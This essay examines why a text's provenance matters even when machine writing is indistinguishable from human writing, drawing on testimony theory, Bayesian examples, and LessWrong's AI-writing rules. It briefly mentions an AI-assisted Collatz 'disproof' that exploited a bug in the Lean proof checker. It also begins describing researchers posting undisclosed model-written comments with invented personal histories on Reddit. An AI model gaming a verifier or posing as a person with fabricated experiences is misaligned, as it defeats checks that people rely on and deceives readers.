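# Why provenance can matter even when AI output is indistinguishable from human work

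## What a reader learns from a source besides the words

The provenance of a text is who or what produced it, from what evidence, and by what process. For most of the history of writing, readers could assume that a person was behind every text. They no longer can, because language models, the programs inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can generate text that passes for a person's work. These models learn patterns from enormous amounts of existing writing and use them to produce new text, much of which is hard to tell from human writing. In *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, Srivastava (2025) calls such texts "epistemic doppelgängers", meaning machine writing similar enough to human writing to fool specialists as well as casual readers.

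Whether a text's source matters depends on what the reader wants from the text. Readers often take people at their word. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for a claim that someone offers for others to believe on the speaker's say-so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts any occasion on which one person tells another something, not only statements in court. For example, readers rely on testimony when they believe a restaurant review, but not when they add up the bill themselves.

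### The identical-texts argument

Suppose a website has two identical posts, one written by a person and the other generated by a model. Readers see only the text, so both posts must have the same effect on a reader's beliefs, and it seems that who or what wrote them cannot matter.

Davis (2025), in *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant*, gives a full version of this argument, using a mathematical mistake from one of Davis's own posts. The post treated the continuous functions on the real line as a space in which each function's size is the least upper bound of its absolute value. The definition of such a space requires every size to be a real number, but some continuous functions grow without bound, so their size would be infinite. A commenter pointed this out. Davis argues that the comment was valuable because it alerted readers to an error, and that the commenter's name and degree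 could not change that value. A language model could have put the same bytes in the site's database, and so could a program that picks characters at random, by an absurd coincidence.

Davis borrows a term from the theory of causal models and says that the text "screens off" the process that produced it. A text screens off its source from a claim when, once a reader knows the text, learning the source would leave the probability of the claim where it was:

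P(claim | text, source) = P(claim | text)

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains screening off with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the chance that the sidewalk is slippery is 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put that chance at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is running, they should raise it to 90%, and knowing that it is night no longer affects their estimate.

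The equation holds well enough for the comment on Davis's mistake, at least among readers who can follow the point about unbounded functions. But Davis adds that the author stops mattering only if the reader is certain what the comment is worth, and that a reader in doubt can reasonably rely on who wrote it. One reply to the essay went further, arguing that a correct correction is worth more when it comes from someone with a known talent for mathematics, because readers who cannot check it can still act on it. Without that reputation to rely on, readers have to work through the mathematics or wait for someone who will.

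In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT (2025) rejects the identical-texts argument and holds that "text does not screen off thought". Much of the essay is about what people want from conversation, such as a mind they can question and watch as it changes. Readers may differ about how much they want that, but the narrower claim that two identical texts can be different evidence follows from arithmetic.

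### A worked example

Suppose a post says its author saw a bus hit a shop front last Tuesday. People post this story with probability 0.09 if the crash happened and 0.01 if it didn't, since some people lie or misremember. A model posts it with probability 0.05 either way, because it has no information about what happened in the street.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 0.09 to 0.01, or 9, for a human author and 1 for the model. A reader updates by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. If the reader starts with even odds on the crash, a post by a person raises them to 9 to 1, and a post by a model leaves them unchanged.

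| What the reader knows about the author | P(post, if the crash happened) | P(post, if it did not) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 | 90% |
| A model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 50% |
| Either, equally likely | 0.07 | 0.03 | 7/3 | 70% |

The figures 0.07 and 0.03 are averages of the two lines above them.

With even odds on the crash, the chance that a person posts the story is half of 0.09 plus half of 0.01, or 0.05, which is also the model's chance. The post therefore gives no evidence about which of them wrote it, and a detector that works from the wording could do no better than chance. Srivastava proposes to measure doubt about authorship as entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Here that doubt is one bit both before and after anyone reads the post. Authorship still matters, because a reader who learns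 it some other way, perhaps from the account's history, should move from 70% to 90% if the author is a person, or to 50% if it is the model.

The share of such posts that people write also matters. If that share is *q*, belief in the crash should be 50% plus 40*q* percentage points, or 54% when people write one in ten. A truthful witness's post then gives readers little evidence of the crash, even though the witness is as honest as before and writes the same words.

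The result also holds without even odds. If the crash has a prior probability of one in five, a person posts the story with probability 0.026 and a model with probability 0.05, so an unlikely story is itself some evidence that a machine wrote it. If people and models are otherwise equally common, a reader who does not know which one wrote the story should give the crash a probability of about 37%. A reader who does know should give it 69% if the author is a person and 20% if it is a model.

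Identical texts can differ as evidence, even though the identical-texts argument is right that they have the same effect on a reader who knows nothing else. Evidence also depends on what would have been written had the world been different. Yudkowsky's *What Is Evidence?* defines evidence as an event linked by cause and effect to whatever one wants to know about. The crash makes the person's post nine times as likely but doesn't change the likelihood of the model's post.

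*Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates the structure with a pair of dice. Normally, you can't infer anything about one die from a 6 on the other, but if you know that the two add up to 7, you can infer that the other die shows 1. The crash and the author are like the two dice, and the post is like their sum. A reader can learn a lot about buses from knowing that the author is human, but only once they have the post.

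This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the source is human. If a person invents stories at random, their story has the same 50% chance of being true as the model's. A model with a feed from a traffic camera might post the story with probability 0.09 if the crash happened and 0.001 if it did not. Its story would then have about a 99% chance of being true, well above the figure for the eyewitness.

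### A number and a collection of war stories

A commenter under TsviBT's essay imagined two posts at opposite extremes. One is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture. The other contains first-person accounts of human rights abuses in the Vietnam War, which the poster gathered by interviewing veterans in nursing homes. According to the commenter, the first post would keep its value if a model had produced the number, but the second would lose its value if a model had produced the accounts, whether or not anyone could tell.

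The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 5, for example, gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Evans (2026), in *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, introduces the conjecture as "Easy to state, hard to prove", and ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical problems, lists it as still open in 2026. A counterexample would be a starting number whose sequence either grows forever or returns to an earlier number without reaching 1. Running the rule could never establish that a sequence grows forever, but a computer could detect a loop by following the rule until a number repeated. The commenter's "easily verifiable" number therefore has to be one that loops.

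A real case of the same kind arrived in July 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) tells how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had worked on it during the football World Cup final. The conjecture, which took its general form in 1939, concerns rules made of polynomials that move the points of a space around. For some of these rules a quantity called the Jacobian determinant comes out as the same nonzero number everywhere, which means that the rule never folds or crushes space around any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial rule could always undo such a rule. Alpöge's counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

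- first, (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second, y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third, 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some work to check by hand but is quick to check with algebra software. The rest is easy to check by hand. The map sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse.

A reader who has done those calculations no longer needs Alpöge's credentials or the model's. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the formula was short enough for other mathematicians to verify easily. When that article appeared, Alpöge had not yet published the prompts or the model's output, so the result stood even though half its provenance was missing. The article also recalls that two famous 20th-century mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, each claimed a proof of the conjecture that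 turned out to contain subtle errors. The check does have to be sound. In the same month, the proof-checking program Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of Collatz that exploited a bug in Lean, as skybrian recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

A reader can't check the veterans' accounts by calculation. The accounts are evidence because the events they describe reached the page through a soldier's memory and an interviewer's notes. If a model had written them, it would have drawn on earlier published writing about the war, so its stories might well resemble real events. But they would add no new cases to the record, which was the reason for collecting the accounts.

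### When judging by origin is a fallacy

An old objection to asking where a claim came from is that its origin doesn't make it false. A dishonest person or a machine can still produce a true statement. Logicians call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy.

The objection that provenance shouldn't matter is sound when the whole argument is on the page. *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates this with Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenage delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving an argument, and a listener reasonably assigns Barry's claim a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. Then both give equally good, full technical arguments with references that check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, the difference between the two probabilities almost disappears.

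A speaker's argument still matters after the listener knows the speaker's credentials. If two speakers have the same credentials but one has a good argument and the other a bad one, the good argument is still far more convincing. Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry between arguments and credentials by the order of causes. If something is true, there tend to be arguments for it, and those arguments persuade the experts. An expert's opinion is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, and a listener who already has the arguments does not need that evidence.

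Asking about the source of a claim is not a fallacy when the claim comes without an argument. A bare assertion about a rock, a bus or a war crime has no reasoning to check, so most of the evidence for it is the speaker's position to know.

Yudkowsky admits that most writing falls somewhere in the middle. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of practice. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people rarely present full technical arguments to audiences able to follow them, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. A much later commenter worried that listeners tend to overrate their ability to follow an argument, and that one flaw they miss can ruin it.

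A page of checkable facts can mislead through what its writer left out. In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007), two sealed boxes are up for auction and one of them holds a diamond. The owner of box B outbids the other owner for a hired arguer, who writes at the bottom of a sheet that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B, such as a blue stamp. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, then works out a probability from them. The two sheets may share many sentences. A buyer could confirm every sign on the arguer's sheet by looking at the boxes and still not know which signs the sheet omits. To know that, the buyer has to know how the arguer produced the sheet.

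In the parable, the hired arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, answers that making a convincing case is hard, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it. A convincing case from a biased source should therefore have a likelihood ratio a little above 1. This account seems better, and it also guards against a misuse that worried Yudkowsky, which is to dismiss any opponent as a clever arguer even when the opponent's claim is plainly true.

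A language model asked for the best case for box B will produce something like the hired arguer's sheet in the parable, but the same model asked to go through the signs on both boxes may produce something closer to the inquirer's. Either way, a reader would learn more from the request than from the fact that a model wrote the answer.

### Whether trust needs support

Philosophers have disagreed since the 18th century about how much a reader must know about a source before believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sorts their answers into three main positions: reductionism, non-reductionism and hybrid views.

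Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot rest on more testimony. The position goes back to David Hume, who thought we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. Trust in other people's words then reduces to perception, memory and inference. Some reductionists ask for grounds to think testimony reliable in general. Critics reply that nobody has time to check more than a small part of it, and that checking one person's word usually means taking another's. Local reductionists ask only for grounds to trust this speaker on this occasion. Even that seems to imply that a three-year-old cannot learn from a parent, or a traveller from a stranger who gives directions to the hotel.

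Non-reductionists hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, their 18th-century forerunner, observed that children are most trusting when they have the least experience, the opposite of what we would expect if trust came from experience. The standard objection to non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. It seems to entitle a reader to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website or, in an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a notebook dropped by visiting aliens and written in what looks like English. On one hybrid view, adults need reasons to believe what they are told, but small children do not.

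The dispute is still open, but it matters less for machine-written text, because reductionists and non-reductionists alike would want to know who wrote the post about the bus. Reid based his presumption on the view that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth as well as to believe it. That view does not apply to a language model, whose honesty depends on how its makers trained it. A non-reductionist who learns that models write half the posts on a site also has a reason to doubt each of them.

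Neither camp has to reject a machine's testimony. Some philosophers think testimony needs more support than sight because people can lie and objects cannot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a testifier could in principle be a reliable robot with no freedom to deceive. Such a robot's track record would satisfy Hume's test.

### Four things a source can add

In the bus example, two numbers, 0.09 and 0.01, represented everything the human author brought to the post. Such numbers can reflect several factors, which can vary independently.

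Speakers have first-hand knowledge of an event when information from it could reach them directly, as it does for veterans who were there. Without that knowledge, even an honest speaker's chance of making a claim if it is true gets closer to their chance of making it if it is false.

Sincerity is agreement between what a speaker expresses and what the speaker believes or feels. A witness who saw the whole crash is no help if they lie about it. In some texts, sincerity is nearly the whole message. Srivastava gives the example of a judge who receives a beautifully written letter of remorse. The letter is about its writer, so if nobody felt the remorse, no other fact can make the letter true.

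Accountability means that someone answers for the claim. TsviBT wants authors to stake some reputation on what they assert, so that readers can track who has been right, give or withdraw credit, and come back with questions. The risk of losing reputation over a falsehood should also lower the 0.01, since fewer people will post an invented crash under a name they care about. Some philosophers go further and hold an assurance view, on which a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe a claim by taking responsibility for its truth.

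A second witness corroborates the first only to the extent that their errors are independent. TsviBT describes a David who decides that a group should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob both got it from Eve, so David has only one witness where he thinks he has two. In the bus example, if two people saw the crash separately and posted about it, a reader could multiply their likelihood ratios, 9 times 9, and move from even odds to almost 99%. If the second person only repeated the first, the figure would stay at 90%, however different the wording.

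## A forum post drafted with a model: who stands behind the claim?

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published the essay *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000* on LessWrong, a forum for long posts about reasoning and AI. He described how AI could let closed religious communities control nearly everything their children read and hear, with novels that share the parents' values and tutors that never mention evolution. The forum's moderators "curated" the essay, recommending it to a wider readership. Shlegeris disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 had written much of it.

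He had given Claude an outline, an older draft with a different structure, and one of his earlier essays as a guide to his style. After several rounds of revision with the model, he substantially edited the result himself. He said that the ideas were his, but that no model had previously turned them into prose of that quality.

Some readers felt tricked. One called machine-written posts a prank that nobody could opt out of, and another expected to leave the forum if people kept posting such text without a warning. A reader who had downvoted the essay blamed the AI for their dislike of it. Shlegeris agreed that the argument was less well organised than usual but said this was his own fault. Another reader had already asked a different model to rewrite the essay in another author's style, as they do with much of the web.

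At the time, LessWrong asked authors who used AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or half an hour for a 1,500-word essay. It also asked them to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. Shlegeris believed he had complied. Even if he had, it remained unclear whether an essay can count as its author's testimony when a model chose much of the wording.

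### A mind that readers can question

TsviBT's essay from the same year, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, gives the fullest case that it can't. TsviBT starts from the idea that people who assert something imply that their words mean roughly what listeners expect, that the sentence fits their real views, and that they came to believe it in a way that usually leads to the truth. They also imply that they will keep thinking, and so can reconsider if a listener later returns with an objection.

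According to TsviBT, nobody stands behind model-written text in the way readers expect of an author. Readers can't cross-examine its author like a witness, or bring together two people who contradict each other to find out why. If the text is wrong, the person who posted it may say that a model wrote that part. TsviBT compares this excuse to false accounting, because the poster would have taken the credit if the claim had been right.

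TsviBT also offers a practical argument against posting such text. If it contains surprising claims that the poster hasn't investigated, the poster doesn't know enough to publish them. A poster who has investigated them could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that posters who have investigated could write something better is doubtful, because plenty of people understand a subject well but write about it slowly or badly. Shlegeris said he used Claude to write faster and better.

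The essay includes an important concession: the more an author changes a model's draft, the less the objection applies. In a later exchange, TsviBT extended this to authors who change nothing, as long as they check the text thoroughly enough that they would have corrected any errors.

### Three replies from the forum

TsviBT had written that no mind behind the text runs experiments or corrects itself, and several commenters objected that models do investigate. One said that OpenAI's GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, wrote code, corrected its own mistakes and looked up information, although it kept no lasting memory of the exchange. TsviBT replied that the claim was about investigations that end in new concepts. Another critic accepted that models rarely do this but thought TsviBT was using "investigate" in a private sense.

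The critics were right about this, and it has been clearer since a model found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But their point doesn't settle who stands behind a forum post. If a model investigates a question and writes up the answer, the result is at most the model's testimony. TsviBT says this too, and adds that even if models turn out to have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who posts it.

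Another commenter replied that human ghostwriters raise nearly the same problem. Someone who hires a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft also takes responsibility for words they didn't write and may not have read closely. The commenter thought this had caused little trouble because ghostwriters cost far more than a few words from a model. The comparison shows that a mind behind the text isn't enough, since a politician's ghostwriter can't tell readers of the memoir why the politician resigned.

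The remaining reply concerned what Shlegeris had written about himself. The commenter who contrasted a Collatz counterexample with veterans' war stories placed Shlegeris's essay somewhere between the two. It contained many harmless uses of "I think", but Shlegeris also recalled spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager, which he said had been good for him, and reported that many people he knew were more optimistic than he was. He then posted the draft he had written before Claude was involved, which contained both passages word for word. The commenter accepted that they were honest, and found it harder to say whether the model had "generated" the essay at all.

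Readers would have had less reason to believe the teenage memory if Claude had invented it, even if it happened to be true. Suppose a model adds the same memory to every draft about childhood, and it is true of 60 authors in 100. If every author for whom it is false deletes it, every published copy is true. If only half of them do, readers see 80 copies, of which 75% are true. Readers need to know whether the author would have removed a false memory, and they can't tell that from the wording.

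One commenter fairly compared choosing the best of a thousand machine-written sonnets to writing a sonnet with a thesaurus, since a person's taste decides the outcome in both cases. The comparison doesn't extend to memoir, because the author has no memory of an invented childhood, even after choosing it from a thousand.

### Giving one's word

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. If phone records confirm a suspect's statement that he was at home, a detective may believe the statement without believing the suspect. With testimony, the hearer usually believes the statement because they trust the speaker.

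Moran sees a puzzle in treating someone's word as ordinary evidence, because speakers choose what to say in order to be believed. Maitra and Nolan (2008), in *Why Take Our Word For It?*, illustrate the worry with a barometer whose readings somebody enters by hand. Anyone who discovers this has to ask what that person intends before relying on the reading. Moran's solution, the assurance view, is that speakers who openly take responsibility for what they say provide a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence.

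Defenders of the assurance view also argue that an assurance is not evidence in the way a fingerprint is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that the person who left it was there, whatever that person intended. Defenders say an assurance counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker meant it to, and nobody can assure someone of something by accident.

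Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling someone something as inviting their trust. If a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he doesn't think this gives him any reason at all to believe it, she can fairly feel slighted. She would have no such complaint if he had only overheard her telling someone else, because she never invited him to trust her. He also wouldn't slight her if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because then he would doubt the watch and not her.

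For Hinchman, a speaker tells a hearer something when the speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe it simply by recognising that intention, and the hearer does recognise it. In return, the hearer may demand that the speaker back the claim up. A speaker who can't has made a claim without grounds and also misled someone who accepted an invitation to trust them.

Speakers can address a whole readership in this way, so an essayist on a forum invites every reader's trust. That helps explain why some of Shlegeris's readers felt cheated, even those who could not point to a particular error. If an author posts a model's paragraph without reading it, the author does not intend readers to believe its claims. On Hinchman's definition, the author has not told them anything, and readers who trust the paragraph do so without having been invited to. But Shlegeris edited his essay heavily and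 was prepared to discuss it, so he could invite readers' trust regardless of who had chosen the words.

### The eavesdropper

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey questions whether assurance gives anyone a better reason to believe. In the version of her case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn secretly listens in. Evelyn knows as much as you do about your friend and is equally good at judging what people say. Your friend has assured only you, yet Evelyn's belief seems to be as well supported as yours.

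In a similar example from Maitra and Nolan, Dean tells Irene that redback spiders are common in the area. Aaron overhears, and Dean, who dislikes him, would rather he didn't know. Aaron has as much reason as Irene to believe what Dean said.

Defenders of the assurance view can reply that Irene may complain to Dean if he was wrong, while Aaron may not. This is true, but the right to complain does not change their evidence about spiders. The assurance view seems to explain well who can hold a speaker accountable, but it is a poor guide to how much to believe.

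Maitra and Nolan then raise a dilemma about knowledge. If Dean guarantees to Irene that a tree is a scribbly gum and she knows he is ignorant about trees, his guarantee doesn't help her. If she knows he is an expert, the guarantee is unnecessary because he can simply name the tree.

They also test the idea that a speaker takes over part of the responsibility for a hearer's belief. Betsy tells Irene that the Goulburn Road is a shortcut to Sydney, Irene passes this on to Dean, who is driving, and they get lost. Irene's excuse, "Betsy told me", is weak if Dean has no reason to trust Betsy. It is much stronger if Irene can add that Betsy has always given her good directions before. Likewise, "Claude told me" does little to excuse an author who posts a model's mistake, but a record of Claude's correct answers to similar questions would be a real defence.

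### Reputation as a stake

On the staking view, Maitra and Nolan's own theory, a speaker's word is ordinary evidence after all. Speakers know that mistakes will make people less likely to believe them next time, so by choosing to speak they risk their reputation, much as someone who bets on rain risks money. Anyone who sees the bet has some evidence that it will rain, whether or not they trust the bettor. This resolves the problem of Evelyn and Aaron, since eavesdroppers have this kind of evidence too.

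The view fits some familiar habits. People believe a friend more readily than a passer-by, partly because a friend has to live with the consequences of being wrong. A speaker who adds "trust me on this" has more to lose if the claim is wrong. An anonymous comment is less persuasive than a signed one, and even a pseudonym helps, because it can gain or lose a reputation. Words spoken at gunpoint or in sleep carry no stake, because the speaker hasn't freely chosen to risk anything on them.

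One objection is that a stranger who gives directions will probably never see the traveller again and so has little to lose. Maitra and Nolan answer that being generally reliable is easier and safer than working out each time whether a mistake would matter. They add that the stranger's stake is only one source of evidence, and that the traveller may also know that most people give honest directions.

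A simple calculation shows how much a stake can tell a hearer. Suppose a speaker gains *b* from making a true claim, loses *L* from making a false one, and gets nothing for keeping quiet. If the speaker's confidence in the claim is *p*, speaking pays when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*L* + *b*)

If a speaker loses nine times as much from a false claim as they gain from a true one, then *L* = 9*b* and the threshold is 9/10. A hearer who knows these stakes can infer from the claim that the speaker is more than 90% confident in it. If the loss and the gain are equal, the hearer can infer only that the speaker is more than 50% confident. If the speaker has nothing to lose, they will make any claim that has a chance of being true.

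With the same stakes, a careful author would check a model's draft. Suppose 80% of its factual claims are true. Posting a claim unchecked loses *b* on average (0.8*b* − 0.2 × 9*b* = −*b*). Checking it first, and deleting it if it is false, gains 0.8*b* on average, minus the effort of checking. The author would therefore check a claim if the effort is less than 0.8*b*, and otherwise leave it out. Either way, readers would see only claims that the author had checked.

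All this assumes that readers always discover false claims. If they discover only some, and an undiscovered false claim benefits the author as much as a true one, the threshold falls quickly. With *L* = 9*b*, the threshold changes as follows.

| Chance that readers discover a false claim | Confidence above which speaking pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% |

If a false claim has a 10% chance of being discovered, an author with no scruples gains nothing from checking a model's draft. Reputation therefore protects readers well against a false statistic that anyone can look up, but much less against an invented memory of being online as a teenager, which hardly anyone but the author could expose. For claims like that, readers depend mainly on the author's honesty.

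The threshold also concerns the speaker's confidence, which can be misplaced. A LessWrong user who dictated posts and had Claude clean up the transcripts was two-thirds of the way through a long series when they first reported that the results were about as good as their normal writing. On rereading the transcripts, the user found them "basically useless" for other readers and replaced almost every sentence, mostly blaming the dictation, which had been too thin for such complicated ideas. The user had staked their reputation in good faith but misjudged what the text conveyed. If authors who feel 90% sure of their model-assisted drafts are right only 70% of the time, readers should be 70% confident in those drafts.

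### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a model's output can't justify a belief unless a person takes responsibility for it. Without that, they write, the output is "evidentially worthless". They share the view of most writers on AI ethics that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. They also draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an act that commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. They conclude that a machine can't assert anything, so a person has to vouch for what it produces.

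Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can infer something from a photocell. But a person who calls a thing red, unlike the parrot, is also committed to its being coloured and not green, and has to give up the claim if either turns out to be false. Brandom also describes a two-year-old who says the house is on fire without understanding what the words mean, and who doesn't grab a favourite toy and run.

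Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like a parrot's squawk. They acknowledge that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green, but reply that it can't stop at a red light or take the blame for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so their argument has to depend mostly on the point about blame.

Their conclusion seems right about responsibility and too strong about evidence. They allow that a person may vouch for a machine after watching it over time and finding that its outputs match the facts. But then the outputs must have been worth something as evidence before anyone vouched for them, or the observer would have learned nothing by watching. Vouching adds a person who has to answer for the claim. If someone challenges the claim, "the machine said so" is only an excuse. To justify the claim, the person vouching needs reasons for relying on the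 machine.

Sparrow and Flenady point out that somebody usually stands behind the machines we use in everyday life. People who rely on a machine are often relying on its designer, its manufacturer or a regulator. It is unfair for an institution to hold someone responsible for output they had no means of checking. Shlegeris was in a good position to vouch for a paragraph about his own adolescence. But someone who posts a model's argument about particle physics without understanding it can offer to take the blame, but can't defend the argument.

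Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar result with two tests. To make an assertion, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to subject it to sanctions. A model trained only to continue text fails the first test. With further training for correctness, it may pass the first but still fails the second. Butlin and Viebahn add that people can use AI systems to produce "proxy assertions" on their behalf, much as a press secretary speaks for a minister, who remains answerable for the statement. This is probably the best description of Shlegeris's essay, in which he made the assertions even though Claude supplied many of the sentences.

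Other philosophers are more willing to count machines as speakers. Ori Freiman argues that existing theories of testimony assume a human speaker, and proposes the category of "AI-testimony" for statements that a machine delivers in ordinary language without a person directly involved. In a 2021 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that AI outputs have meaningful content, which Sparrow and Flenady deny. One established theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls testimonial reliabilism, also seems to leave room for machines. It holds that a hearer's belief is justified if the processes that produced it are reliable, and it does not require the speaker to feel shame or risk punishment.

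Much of this disagreement is about what to call "testimony". A reader who leaves that open can still ask whether something other than a person's accountability could give them equally good grounds for belief.

### Whether a track record can replace a person

One candidate is the reputation of the company that built the model. Developers lose customers if their models are often wrong, so they have good reason to reduce the overall rate of errors. But a single false sentence in one user's draft does the company almost no harm, so *L* in the formula is tiny for any particular claim, even if it is large for the product as a whole. A reader can use the company's reputation to judge roughly how accurate its model is on average, but it gives them little reason to believe this sentence in particular.

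Maitra and Nolan discuss a politician who has been right 25 times out of 25 and so might seem to have little to lose from one mistake. They suggest that people may remember errors better than successes, or judge mostly by recent claims. Either would keep the politician careful. An error in a private chat with a model is less likely to harm its reputation in this way, since usually only one person sees it.

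Models also differ from people in how often they decline to answer. On the staking view, the hearer learns something from the speaker's choice to speak. A reader can't learn this from a source that answers every question. In TsviBT's experience in 2025, people without special knowledge of crop rotation or 17th-century Spain would usually admit it, while models asked about reproductive biology routinely gave misleading or outdated summaries.

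A developer could fix this by imposing the same stakes during training. Suppose a model scores one point for a correct answer, loses nine for a wrong one, and gets zero for "I don't know". To maximise its score, it should answer only when the chance of being right is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, which is also the threshold for the speaker with a reputation to protect. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, readers could learn as much from its answers as from that speaker's claims, even though they can't punish the model.

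A measured track record is the other possible support for the claim. Maitra and Nolan describe someone who buys an old barometer at a garage sale. Even if it happens to work, the buyer can't learn the air pressure from it without first checking that it does. After that check, it no longer matters that a barometer can't care about its reputation.

The check can be short. A source that is right 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of answering 29 questions in a row correctly, so 29 correct answers in a row are fairly good evidence that a source is right more often than that. Few readers have verified 29 claims by any one forum member, but a tester can ask a model thousands of questions. For many factual claims, the model may therefore have the better-documented record.

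The track record has to cover the same kind of claim, though, and the same version of the model. A reader can't use thousands of correct answers about chemistry to judge what a model writes about how Shlegeris spent his teenage years, because the model has to rely on what he tells it.

A user in LessWrong's policy discussion proposed giving models reputations. Each model would have an account, a lasting memory and a score from readers' votes, and could endorse or disown any post it helped write. Readers could then penalise a model publicly, which would come close to meeting Butlin and Viebahn's requirement of sanctions. Whether it met the requirement would presumably depend on whether a falling score changed what the model wrote afterwards. Even then, the model couldn't vouch for the memories or motives of the person who posted the text.

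### The forum's rules in 2026

By March 2026, LessWrong had replaced its guideline with a labelling rule. The moderators admitted that the ban on the typical AI style had amounted to a ban on using models at all, which they enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. Authors may now include as much model output as they like if they put it in a block labelled with the model's name.

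"Output" includes text that a model wrote and a person revised, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Computer code and light editing by a model are exempt. Under these rules, much of Shlegeris's essay would now belong in a block. Software checks the text outside the blocks in each new post for signs of machine writing and rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators decided to lower that threshold and apply it to established users too.

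The announcement credits TsviBT's essay, but its reasoning requires only that the poster didn't write the text, whether or not models have minds. On this account, plagiarism steals credit and also misinforms readers about what the poster believes. If a reader asks why the poster is so confident about some claim, the poster may reread it and realize they aren't confident. A moderator later confirmed in the LessWrong discussion that the policy takes no position on whether a model's text is testimony. The policy holds only that the text is not the testimony of the person who posts it, so it treats a model and a human ghostwriter alike.

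Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that the rule lumped together very different amounts of human work. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his own style, and edits the result. He suggested letting authors declare instead that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that this was roughly the right standard, but that people, including many of the forum's most respected users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Authors who want to vouch for a heavily edited post can ask the moderators to look at it first. The moderators said Nanda's posts were fine, and the detector had given all four a score of zero.

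The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a looser policy. It requires authors to disclose their use of models and makes low-quality posts less visible, but otherwise lets readers decide what is worth their time.

LessWrong's labels show who worded a passage, which is not always what a reader most needs to know. Authors don't have to label facts and arguments they found with a model's help if they write the sentences themselves. One LessWrong commenter thought this help was more important to disclose than help with wording, and suggested flagging any fact that came from a model and that nobody had independently verified. Under the current rule, an author can take a false statistic from a model, rewrite the sentence around it and publish it without a label. Readers then have to rely on the author's reputation and the chance that somebody checks the number.

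## Invented personal histories in a Reddit debate forum

Shlegeris could have deleted a false memory from Claude's draft, because he knew what his own teenage years had been like. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted model-written comments containing memories that no real person had on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Users post an opinion they accept may be wrong, and others argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

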